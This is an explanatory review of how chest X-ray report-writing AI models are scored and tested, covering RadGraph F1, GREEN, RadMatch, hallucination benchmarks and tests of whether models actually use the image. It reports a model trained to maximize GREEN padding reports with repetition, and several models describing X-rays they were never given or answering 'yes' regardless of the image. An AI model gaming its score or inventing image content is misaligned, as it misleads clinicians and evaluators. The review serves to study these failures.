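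RadGraph F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for matching entities and one for matching relations, as *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains. Entities must match in both wording and type, so a pneumothorax that is present does not match one that is absent. Marking up the example by hand gives eight entities and five relations for the reference, and six entities and three relations for the model's text. Three entities and one relation match:

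entities: 2 × 3 / (8 + 6) ≈ 0.43

relations: 2 × 1 / (5 + 3) = 0.25

RadGraph F1 ≈ 0.34

If the model had put the effusion on the left, the score would rise to 0.54, so the RadGraph score reflects which side the report names. But the score also depends on exact wording. The correct report, with "tiny pneumothorax" and "normal cardiac silhouette", gets 0.30, slightly less than the wrong text.

*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026) reports that published systems usually have a RadGraph F1 between about 0.15 and 0.49. It argues that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, because the software makes mistakes when it extracts entities and relations. This is a fair concern for correct reports that are worded differently, though not for a word-for-word copy, since the software would make the same mistakes on both texts. A RadGraph F1 of 0.25 is therefore hard to interpret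 on its own.

### Error counts by a language model

A language model can recognize that "tiny" and "small" mean much the same, and that "left" and "right" do not. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, used one to read the two reports side by side. It counts the findings that match and sorts the errors into six types:

- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
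- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change

It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If no findings match, GREEN is 0. The model's text in the example misses a pneumothorax, puts an effusion on the wrong side and reports an enlarged heart that isn't there. If all three errors count as significant and nothing matches, the text scores 0. If the language model counted the effusion as a match despite the wrong side, the score would be 1/4. Removing the words "No pneumothorax" would not change the score, because the finding would still be missing.

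| Score | Text with "No pneumothorax" | Text that never mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Label F1, silence counts as "absent" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Label F1, CXR-LLaVA's rule | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Label F1, side must match | 0 | 0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| GREEN | 0 | 0 |

Ostmeier and colleagues made GREEN cheap to run by having GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and training a model with seven billion parameters to imitate its answers. A hospital can run this model on its own computers without sending out patients' reports. CheXprompt, which Zambrano Chaves and colleagues introduced along with LLaVA-Rad, uses GPT-4 itself and counts the same six types of error as GREEN, but doesn't turn the counts into a fraction.

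The program that Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) describe in *RadMatch* has a language model list the findings in each report and pair up those that describe the same thing, then grades the differences. It stores every decision, so a radiologist can look up why it counted an error.

Extra matched findings can raise GREEN's fraction, a weakness that a plain count of errors avoids. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the whole text of each report, its GREEN score rose by 0.08 on average, while RadMatch's error count hardly changed. They also cite an earlier project in which a model trained to maximize GREEN came to write reports up to 2.5 times as long as before, mostly through repetition.

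### Agreement with radiologists

The usual test of a score is whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists do. Kendall's tau measures this by taking every possible pair of reports:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The version used in these studies also corrects for ties. Corbière and colleagues collected results on three sets of chest X-ray reports in which radiologists had marked the errors. The comparison is with the radiologists' count of all errors for ReXVal (200 texts), and with their count of significant errors for RadEvalExpert (624 texts) and RadPref (200 texts).

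| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| One radiologist with another | 0.81 | – | 0.77 |

Many papers validate their scores only on ReXVal, which makes the scores look better than they are. ReXVal's 200 texts are reports on other patients, so many are obviously wrong. The number of words in each text, which has nothing to do with its accuracy, reaches a tau of 0.59 there, about the same as RadGraph F1. The texts in RadEvalExpert came from three report-writing models, which is closer to how researchers use these scores. On that set, word overlap and RadGraph F1 barely correlate with the number of significant errors in a report.

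The table does not include label F1, but an earlier study summarized in *Faithful AI in Medicine* found that this score did not agree with radiologists' judgments either.

Error counts correlate more strongly with radiologists' judgments. On ReXVal, GREEN's count of all errors has a tau of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for the GREEN score itself. CheXprompt's tau is above 0.75 for all errors and above 0.70 for significant ones. CheXprompt's count differed from the radiologists' average by 0.55 errors per report, while a single radiologist differed from the average of the others by 0.71.

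Ostmeier and colleagues also tested whether GREEN matches radiologists' preferences between reports. Two radiologists chose between pairs of reports on 100 X-rays, and the researchers excluded the cases on which the two disagreed. GREEN matched the radiologists' choice in 62% of the remaining cases (95% confidence interval 49% to 75%), so its true rate of agreement could be no better than chance.

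Corbière and colleagues used a single request to ask RadMatch's language model, Gemma 4 31B, for the number of significant errors. It reached 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, slightly more than RadMatch, so RadMatch's advantage doesn't come from its separate steps. The steps do let people check the count. Radiologists who reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations, mostly CT scans, confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted.

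Error counts depend partly on which language model does the counting. RadMatch found an average of 1.41 errors per report on ReXVal with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.62 with GPT-4.1, although both models ranked the reports about equally well. When counts come from different papers, a new chatbot could therefore appear to make fewer errors than an old one only because a different model counted them.

### Why an error count does not measure harm

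Corbière and colleagues also show that the number of errors is only loosely related to their importance. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 100 chest or abdominal CT reports three times, inserting up to seven errors that were meant to be clinically significant. Four radiologists, two for each text, then marked every error they found without knowing what Claude had inserted. They logged 1,582 errors and judged only 29% of them significant, meaning likely to change the patient's treatment or follow-up. More than half of the logged errors were invented findings, and the radiologists judged 71% of those insignificant.

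The 29% applies to these CT reports, not to chest X-rays in general. In the chest X-ray sets, going by the average counts that Corbière and colleagues give, radiologists judged about 52% of errors significant on RadPref, 71% on ReXVal and 84% on RadEvalExpert. These shares vary too much to estimate the number of serious errors by applying a standard percentage to the total.

Counting only significant errors helps, but radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant. In the CT study, the tau between two radiologists' counts was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. Radiologists also disagreed with some of RadMatch's ratings. They accepted 75 of the 100 errors it had rated significant and downgraded the other 25, most of them to insignificant.

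An error's significance also depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. In RadMatch's scheme, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor suspected an embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lungs), but routine if nobody had asked about one.

GREEN gives all significant errors the same weight, even though some are much more dangerous than others. Suppose two reports describe the earlier patient, who has a small left pneumothorax, a left effusion and a normal heart. One gets the effusion and the heart right but denies the pneumothorax. The other gets the pneumothorax and the effusion right but calls the heart enlarged. If both errors count as significant, each report scores 2/3. The first error could delay urgent treatment, while the second would more likely lead to an unnecessary heart scan. Whether either error harms the patient depends on what the doctor does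 next, which no comparison of two texts can measure.

An error count is easier to interpret next to a simple baseline. Corbière and colleagues used the same report, describing a normal chest, for every patient. On MIMIC-CXR, this fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per examination by RadMatch's count. Three of the ten chest X-ray models they tested did clearly better, and the best, CheXagent-2, had 2.08. On the Indiana collection, where most X-rays are normal, the best model had 0.37 significant errors per examination, but the fixed report had only 0.38 without using the X-rays at all.

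### The reference report as a standard

All these scores treat the radiologist's report as correct. The readers who thought aloud for Sharma and colleagues provide a check on this, because several of them read many of the same X-rays and each X-ray also had an original Stanford report. The table shows how well the readers agreed with one another (1 is perfect agreement) and how often they named a finding in the original report.

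| Finding | Agreement between readers | Findings in the report that readers also named |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 55.4% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 82.5% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| Edema | 0.71 | 64.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 41.9% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% |

GREEN counts a missing finding when the reference report mentions pneumonia and the model's text does not. But with agreement between radiologists this low, a second radiologist might well have left pneumonia out too. A difference of a few points in a pneumonia score may reflect only which radiologist wrote the reference report.

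For pneumothorax, the readers agreed almost perfectly with one another, yet they named only about half of the cases in the original reports. A model that matched these readers exactly would appear to miss nearly half of them when scored against those reports.

The reason isn't clear. Inexperience does not seem to explain it, since fully qualified radiologists matched the original reports less often overall than trainees did. The patient's history may be part of the reason. Readers who referred to it agreed with the report on pneumothorax 16 percentage points more often. But when Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same X-ray, the average advantage of using the history across all findings shrank to 1.4 points.

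Agreement between several readers is a better standard than one report, though it isn't proof, because they can all overlook the same faint line.

### Reasons that the scores do not check

Radiologists leave most of their reasoning out of their reports, so the reference often contains nothing to compare a chatbot's reasons with. A good explanation can even lower the score. If a model copied a ten-word reference report exactly and added a correct ten-word reason, its ROUGE-L score would fall from 1 to 0.67. An error count might also treat a correct supporting detail as an invented finding if the radiologist had not written it down.

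RadGraph is the only one of these systems with a category for inference. Its "suggestive of" relation links an observation, such as an opacity, to another that the radiologist inferred from it, such as pneumonia. But these links make up only about 4% of the relations that the software found in 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports, so they have little effect on the score. A match also shows only that the model's text contains the same link as the radiologist's report, not that the link is sound.

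Suppose a chatbot writes, "There is fluid around the left lung because the right lung is clear". The reasoning is wrong, since a clear right lung is no evidence of fluid on the left. But if the reference confirms both findings, the explanation loses no points on label F1 and could get a full score on GREEN, which has no error type for bad reasoning.

To catch this, someone has to judge whether the stated reason supports the conclusion. Sharma and colleagues asked radiologists to rate this "causal support" on a five-point scale. In their example of a high score, the model's stated reason for finding no effusion is that the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs look sharp, as a radiologist would expect when no fluid has collected there.

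## Counting invented and missed findings

If a chatbot invents a pneumothorax, a doctor can check the X-ray for it, but if the chatbot misses one, nothing in its text prompts the doctor to look. Researchers therefore sort errors by type as well as counting them. The hypothetical examples below all concern one patient, whose X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion and no other abnormality.

| Type of error | What the chatbot writes |
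|---|---|
| Fabrication | "There is a left pneumothorax." |
| Omission | "The heart size is normal", with no mention of the effusion |
| Wrong side | "Small right pleural effusion." |
| Wrong severity | "Large left pleural effusion." |
| Faulty inference | "The effusion shows that the patient has cancer." |
| Contradiction | "Small left pleural effusion. No fluid around either lung." |
| Invented detail | "The effusion is 3.2 cm deep", from an image with no scale |

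Reporting a finding on the wrong side of the chest can count as one error or as two, a fabrication and an omission. A chatbot can also draw a faulty inference from a real finding, such as concluding that a patient has cancer because the X-ray shows an effusion, which heart failure or an infection can also cause. Studies disagree about whether an omission is a hallucination, so their overall rates are hard to compare.

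### Six models on 856 X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, published in May 2026, Wang and Li tested six models on 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. They treated 153 of the X-rays as normal because their reports had no positive labels. Another 212 had one finding, 241 had two or three, and 250 had four or more.

Each model received three requests for every X-ray: to describe all visible findings with their location and severity, to answer a yes-or-no question about a single finding, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). This produced 15,408 outputs.

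Five of the six models were general chatbots: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, picks the labels that best match the image instead of writing free text. Neither LLaVA-Med nor CXR-LLaVA was included. The results apply to the tested versions, not to the models available in December 2026.

Software searched each output for 12 findings, accounted for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the result with the CheXpert labels from the radiologist's report. An output counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one fabrication or omission. Depending on the model, 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs were hallucinated. The table gives error rates in percent, and its last column gives balanced accuracy for the yes-or-no questions.

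| Model | All outputs | Normal X-rays | Open description | List of diagnoses | Yes-or-no | Balanced accuracy, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9 | 7.6 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 27.6 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1 | 69.3 | 81.7 | 98.8 | 20.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 96.5 | 29.8 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 20.8 | 52.7 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 33.9 | – |
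| Qwen2-VL | 82.3 | 43.4 | 83.2 | 98.8 | 65.0 | 54.8 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash have almost the same overall error rate, but Gemini 3 Flash made far more errors on normal X-rays. BiomedCLIP rarely invented a finding on a normal X-ray, but it made errors on 66% to 81% of the abnormal ones, mostly by missing findings.

Open descriptions had errors much more often than yes-or-no answers, but an open description can be wrong about any of 12 findings, while a yes-or-no question tests only one. The higher error rate therefore doesn't show that yes-or-no answers are more reliable about any one finding.

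The models tended to report common findings too often and miss rare ones. Lung opacity had the highest fabrication rate (29.6%), followed by pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%). The highest omission rates were for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (79.8%), fracture (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). Only 18 of the X-rays showed a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax, so the omission rates for those two findings are imprecise.

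Wang and Li used Gemini as a judge for the finer types of error. Its counts and the software's counts for GPT-5.1, which covered only fabrications and omissions, came to 44,888 errors. Half were fabrications and 30% were omissions. The rest were 2,921 faulty inferences, 1,888 errors of severity, 1,311 invented details, 1,299 errors of location, 149 contradictions and 1,218 stock phrases that would suit almost any X-ray.

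### A high score for always answering "yes"

The expected answer was "yes" for 79% of the yes-or-no questions. A model that always outputs "yes" would therefore be 79% accurate but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

LLaVA-NeXT scored almost exactly that, with 79.1% accuracy and 50.0% balanced accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash was close, at 79.2% and 52.7%. These two models had the lowest error rates on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.1 was right only 70.2% of the time but had the best balanced accuracy, so someone choosing by error rate would have picked the wrong model. Qwen2-VL usually answered no, correctly rejecting 88.8% of absent findings but confirming only 20.8% of real ones.

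The "no" questions were also less varied than they seem, because 153 of the roughly 180 were about normal X-rays. A normal X-ray has no positive labels, so every question about one had to have the answer "no". A model could answer most of the "no" questions correctly by noticing that the X-ray looks normal, without looking for the finding in question.

### Invented findings on normal X-rays

Wang and Li emphasize that five of the six models invented disease on normal X-rays. Their published totals show that the error rate depended heavily on the type of request. LLaVA-NeXT made errors in about 318 of its 459 outputs on normal X-rays. If it answered yes to all 153 yes-or-no questions about these X-rays, as its balanced accuracy suggests, those answers make up almost half of the errors. Most of the other errors must then be in lists of possible diagnoses, which leaves an invented finding in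 only about 8% to 15% of its open descriptions of normal X-rays.

By contrast, the same calculation shows that at least 67% of Gemini 3 Flash's open descriptions contained an invented finding, even if all its yes-or-no answers and lists of diagnoses for normal X-rays were wrong.

The paper also reports that errors were most severe on normal X-rays, where about 52% received the highest severity grade, compared with 27% to 44% on abnormal X-rays. The scoring partly explains this, because a normal X-ray has no labeled finding to miss and the paper's example of the highest grade is a pneumothorax invented on a normal image. When counted per output instead of as a share of all errors, severe errors were most common on normal X-rays only for Gemini 3 Flash, and they were least common there for Qwen2-VL.

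A more neutral request produced far fewer false alarms in an older study. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models*, tested four models from June 2024 with the prompt "Please describe the image." Two lung specialists scored the answers. GPT-4o described all 30 normal X-rays as normal, compared with 29 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 28 for Gemini 1.0 and 24 for GPT-4 Turbo.

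However, these models missed a lot of disease. The other 217 X-rays were chosen because their main finding was obvious, and GPT-4o failed to mention it in 147 of them. It did not mention an enlarged heart in any of the 20 X-rays chosen to show one. When it detected something, it often got the side wrong, with 21 left-right errors among 44 partly correct answers. The two studies used different models and images, so the wording of the request is only one possible reason for the difference on normal X-rays.

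### Long answers and confident answers

In Wang and Li's study, outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. They measured how well length predicts errors using the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen output with an error is longer than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 means length predicts errors no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The AUC was 0.78 overall and ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 for individual models.

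The type of request explains much of this link. Lists of diagnoses were long and nearly always counted as wrong, while yes-or-no answers were short and usually counted as right. Within each type of request, the AUC was 0.79 for lists of diagnoses, 0.65 for open descriptions and 0.45 for yes-or-no answers. Length is therefore a modest warning sign for open descriptions and isn't useful for yes-or-no answers.

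Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, even if their individual statements are just as reliable. If each statement independently had a 5% chance of being false, 10% of two-statement answers would contain an error, compared with 64% of twenty-statement answers. But length is a poor way to compare models. GPT-5.1's open descriptions were much longer than Gemini 3 Flash's (2,084 characters on average compared with 1,229) but contained errors less often.

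The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. Wang and Li compared this with how often the outputs were free of errors, using the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group × |stated confidence − accuracy|)

Each group contains answers with similar stated confidence, and a score of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy. Qwen2-VL had the worst score, 0.725. Its stated confidence was 100% for 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error. That group alone contributes 0.89 × 0.736, or about 0.66, to its score. GPT-5.1 scored 0.411, LLaVA-NeXT 0.282, BiomedCLIP 0.181 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.113.

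Gemini 3 Flash's low score is hard to interpret. About 71% of its outputs contained an error, so a score of 0.113 across all of them would mean an average stated confidence of about 40% or less. The score may instead come from a subset of answers, because the researchers could use only answers in which software found a confidence figure. They left out InternVL2 because it gave too few usable answers.

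### What the headline rates count

The range of 61.9% to 82.3% includes outputs that miss findings as well as outputs that invent them, so it is not the share with invented content. If an X-ray has four findings, an output that correctly names three and misses the fourth counts the same as one that invents a pneumothorax.

The reference labels can also be wrong, as the two radiologists' check of MIMIC-CXR showed. If a model mentions a real finding that the report leaves out, it counts as a fabrication. A difference in wording could have the same result. Consolidation is a type of lung opacity, but the two have separate labels, so a model that writes "opacity" may not match a report that says "consolidation". Wang and Li tested one source of doubt by treating uncertain labels as negative, which raised the error rates by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

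The request for a differential diagnosis is the weakest part of the test. A good answer names several conditions, most of which the patient doesn't have, and a keyword search can count each of those as a fabrication. The five chatbots had error rates of 96.5% to 98.8% on this task, so high that the scores can hardly distinguish a sensible list from a careless one. The researchers acknowledge that the request may encourage speculation.

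The paper's two authors, who have training in clinical informatics, checked the keyword software's scoring by reviewing 250 outputs. No radiologist checked it. The software's results closely matched theirs (F1 of 0.959). This suggests that the software finds differences between an output and the reference, but it doesn't show that the reference describes the X-ray correctly.

The judge, Gemini, did much worse than its F1 score of 0.907 suggests. Of 38 outputs that the human checkers considered free of errors, it flagged 34. A judge that flagged every output would have scored 0.90. Gemini also recorded 3,511 omissions in answers to the yes-or-no questions, although the software found only about 1,700 of those answers wrong. It apparently penalized models for not mentioning findings nobody had asked about. Most of the paper's rates of severe error, which range from 36.4% to 80.2%, depend on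 this judge and are therefore unreliable.

Some results are more reliable. The balanced accuracy figures are for one named finding at a time, so listing diagnoses or omitting findings the model was not asked about does not affect them. Label errors could change these figures but would not explain why LLaVA-NeXT almost always answered yes. Gemini 3 Flash invented findings on normal X-rays even when every list of diagnoses is excluded. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence is nearly always 100%, so it is uninformative under any scoring rule. CXR-LLaVA's poor detection of pneumothorax is also consistent with the tendency to miss rare findings.

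### Tests of LLaVA-Med and chest X-ray models

Two earlier benchmarks counted invented findings in reports by LLaVA-Med and by models trained on chest X-rays. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MedVH*, used 200 images from MIMIC-CXR, and Chang and colleagues used 490 in 2025. Both calculated the same fraction:

share invented = findings only in the model's report / all findings in the model's report

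| Model | Gu and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 46.1% | 6.9% |
| LLM-CXR | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4V (2024) or GPT-4o (2025) | 66.5% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 73.7% | 19.7% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and the two trained on chest X-rays invented the least. But for those two models and LLaVA-Med, the rates differ between columns by a factor of four to seven, although the images came from the same collection. The two teams used different labeling software and different samples, so a statement such as "CheXagent invents 7% of its findings" means little without the scoring method. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) also found high rates for LLaVA-Med, but it reused the 2025 test, so it adds little independent evidence.

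*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced Med-HallMark, a benchmark with five levels of error severity that its developers defined with the help of clinicians. A catastrophic error scores 0, a critical one 0.2, an error about size or location 0.4, one caused by a misleading question 0.6, a minor one 0.8 and a correct sentence 1. A report's score is the average over its sentences, so it ignores omissions, which is the opposite weakness to that of Wang and Li's count.

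Under this rule, a report that says only that the image shows ribs, lungs and a heart gets a perfect score. MiniGPT-4, a general model, scored 0.88 for its reports, while XrayGPT, which was trained on chest X-rays, scored 0.79. Versions of LLaVA-Med fine-tuned on short answers got no score because they could not write a usable report.

Other tests use questions that contain a false assumption. A doctor might ask how large a pneumothorax is when there isn't one. Gu and colleagues gave models 500 questions of this kind about chest X-rays, each with an option to mark the question as clinically incorrect. LLaVA-Med chose that option 0.4% of the time, CheXagent 18.2% and GPT-4V 35.6%.

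They also asked the models to review an answer supposedly written by a physician. LLaVA-Med disagreed with 30.8% of wrong answers but with 54.0% of correct ones, so a doctor could not use its agreement as a second opinion. CheXagent disagreed with most answers, whether wrong (96.4%) or correct (76.8%).

LLaVA-Med scored even lower on the newest benchmark of this type. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, November 2026) mixed ordinary questions with ones that had mismatched images, false assumptions or false suggestions. On the 192 chest X-ray questions, LLaVA-Med was right 4.2% of the time, compared with 60.9% for MedGemma 27B, 73.4% for GPT-4o and 77.1% for Qwen3-VL 8B. Across all image types, LLaVA-Med answered only 22.8% of the ordinary questions correctly, so it had trouble even when the questions weren't misleading.

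In paired questions about real and invented findings, training on chest X-rays helped CheXagent with some tasks but not others. *Worse than Random?* reports that the model correctly judged whether a chest X-ray was abnormal in 76.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 42.8% on naming the findings, compared with 37.6% for guessing, but only 9.4% on identifying their position, compared with 37.1% for guessing.

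In October 2026, Zou and colleagues proposed a narrower category, the "visually irrelevant hallucination". It covers any clinical phrase that the image contradicts or doesn't adequately support. It excludes omissions and anything that can't be judged from the image alone, such as the patient's history. The category applies to single phrases, so one such error can be marked in an otherwise correct report.

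To test whether such phrases could be detected, the researchers took 100 correct statements and made a false copy of each with one small change, such as swapping left for right, reversing a negation, altering the severity or naming a different finding. Two clinicians reviewed all 200 statements. The researchers' program, CLEAR, blurs the part of the image that a phrase seems to refer to and checks whether the model's answer changes. On the phrases from reports, it had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it rated a false phrase as riskier than a true one about 80% of the time.

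CLEAR had a similar AUC on phrases that LLaVA-Med (0.79) and MedGemma 4B (0.80) wrote about MIMIC-CXR images. The average probability that each model had given its own words distinguished hallucinations less well, with AUCs of 0.59 for LLaVA-Med and 0.67 for MedGemma. Two language models labeled the hallucinations by comparing the text with the reference report, so these labels have the same weakness as other text-based references.

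### Proposed causes

Random word choice explains little of the error rate. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Errors remained common when Wang and Li set it to zero. When Gu and colleagues tried several temperatures with GPT-4V, its accuracy hardly changed.

*Worse than Random?* provides better evidence for poor vision. When open-source models were given GPT-4o's description of each image, their accuracy rose by an average of 9.4 percentage points. However, it also rose by an average of 6.5 points when the models wrote their own descriptions before answering, which added no new visual information. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that models don't use everything their encoders provide. These averages cover CT and MRI as well as X-rays.

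Giving more weight to the image doesn't always reduce invented findings. Chang and colleagues tested PAI, a method that does this by increasing the weight of visual tokens, on LLaVA-Med. The model's accuracy on closed questions about chest X-rays rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of invented findings in its reports also rose, from 20.9% to 27.3%.

Another proposed cause is that models repeat the patterns of their training text. Gu and colleagues suggest that when a model writes one term, it becomes more likely to add others that often appear with it, and that longer answers give more opportunity for this. The excess of common findings in HalluCXR fits this idea, as does NV-Reason-CXR-3B's mistake of inferring a pneumothorax from a chest drain. But none of these researchers changed how often a finding appeared in the training data and measured the effect. Wang and Li blame the errors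 on normal X-rays on an excess of abnormal reports in training, an explanation that is plausible but also untested.

The wording of a request affects how well the models answer. When Gu and colleagues told the models that the answer under review came from a student and might be wrong, all but one did better. In Cao and Peng's benchmark, average accuracy was 51.3% on ordinary questions and 15.8% on questions that contained an explicit false claim. A doctor who asks "Why does this patient have pneumonia?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks what the X-ray shows.

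A model can read an image correctly and still draw a faulty inference because it lacks medical knowledge. Chang and colleagues tested this with 2,317 questions about what a given finding suggests, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the answers from 0 (no hallucination) to 5. GPT-4o scored 0.77, LLaVA-Med 1.5 scored 1.76, CheXagent scored 2.08 and XrayGPT scored 4.78. Models that invented fewer findings in their reports did not always explain findings better. XrayGPT had invented fewer than LLaVA-Med, and CheXagent had invented the fewest of all, but both scored worse than LLaVA-Med on these questions.

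A model can also read the image correctly but fail to account for the patient's history. On 2,000 questions that combined an X-ray with details from the patient's records, GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT 13B were right more than 80% of the time, and the medical models generally did worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that medical training may weaken a model's general reasoning.

Cao and Peng draw a similar conclusion from comparing models of the same size, in which Qwen3-VL 4B scored 64.2% across all image types and MedGemma 4B scored 27.0%. But Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3, so the gap could come from differences between Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. Testing MedGemma against Gemma 3 on the same misleading questions would show whether medical training was responsible.

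## Testing whether the explanation depends on the image

A chatbot's text can match the radiologist's report even if the chatbot did not use the X-ray. To test whether it did, researchers change only one thing and check whether the text changes. The table lists six such changes, using the example of a chatbot that has correctly reported fluid around the left lung.

| Test | What the researchers change | What a reliable chatbot does |
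|---|---|---|
| Removal | They send the question without the X-ray | Asks for the X-ray |
| Replacement | They send another patient's X-ray, which shows no fluid | Stops reporting fluid |
| Covering | They black out the base of the left lung | Stops reporting fluid there, or notes that the area is hidden |
| Blurring | They blur the X-ray | Notes the poor quality |
| Reordering | They show a series of the patient's X-rays backward | Writes "worsened" where it wrote "improved" |
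| Editing | They change "fluid" to "no fluid" in the chatbot's own reasoning before it answers | Changes its answer to match |

Editing the reasoning tests whether the reasons a model writes are the ones that produced its answer, a property called faithfulness, whereas the other changes measure image dependence.

### Taking the image away

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues sent frontier models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted each one as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret "this chest X-ray", GPT-5 gave a complete report of normal findings, describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart.

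The mirage rate depends on the wording of the request. When the researchers added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The same models produced them less often in their ordinary chat apps, until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1". The request that led Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose nonexistent chest X-rays contained a similar line, which falsely indicated that an image was attached. Hospital software could send the same false information if an image upload failed.

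Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-ray models. They asked four models to interpret an X-ray without supplying one, and report that all four described disease every time. Their results table labels this figure "response rate", so it may count any answer, not only descriptions of disease. One of the four was trained on radiologists' spoken reasoning and the points they marked on the image, but it still failed to detect that the X-ray was missing.

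A likely cause is that training examples always come with a matching image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the usual training objective therefore does not penalize a model for describing an image it was never given.

### How to read a mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's benchmark accuracy remains without images:

mirage score = 100 × accuracy without images / accuracy with images

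For example, MicroVQA is a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them correctly without the images, which is 43.8%, and 61.5% correctly with them:

mirage score = 100 × 43.8 / 61.5 ≈ 71

Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

The mirage score is not corrected for lucky guesses. MicroVQA offers five possible answers to each question, so random guessing without images would be right 20% of the time and would give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, where a model that is 70% accurate with images and guesses at random without them gets a mirage score of 71, even though those guesses use nothing in the text.

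Individual scores also differ widely from the average. Counts elsewhere in the paper imply a score of only 47 for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and 49 on MedXpertQA. On both benchmarks, images added more accuracy than the model achieved without them, which contradicts the paper's statement that images added less for every model and benchmark.

One proposed remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Doing this for three models left 240 MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That score is below the 20% expected from guessing because the method keeps only questions that all three models had already got wrong once without the image. The drop therefore understates how much GPT-5.1 gets from the images.

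When the image was missing, GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question if the researchers said so and asked for its best guess than if they didn't mention it. Benchmark developers often use this kind of request to find questions that can be answered without an image, so they probably miss some.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays, with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 examinations. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions with the X-rays removed. On a private test set, it scored higher than every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

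This model can only have learned patterns in the questions and answers. To give two invented examples, a question about the position of a breathing tube implies that the patient has one, and a model can learn to pick the longest option if the correct one tends to be the most detailed. The researchers suggest that language models introduce such hidden patterns when they generate benchmark questions.

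A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays. A model that beats radiologists on it may only be better at ReXVQA's questions, because the radiologists presumably had not practiced on 100,000 of them. But the result doesn't show how the frontier models, which had not received this training, got their scores. They may have used the X-rays for many of their answers.

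The researchers describe the text-only model's explanations as comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that the model received the image.

### Inventing a missing image and ignoring a real one

A model that describes an image it was never given may still use an image when it has one. MedGemma 1.5 described disease without an X-ray in the test by Sharma and colleagues. In the June 2026 audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, it also answered yes-or-no questions without one, with "No" about 92% of the time, but when it had an X-ray, its answers clearly depended on what the X-ray showed. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images. The benefit of an image also varies by type of question, with accuracy gains ranging from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across the ten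 subject areas in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*.

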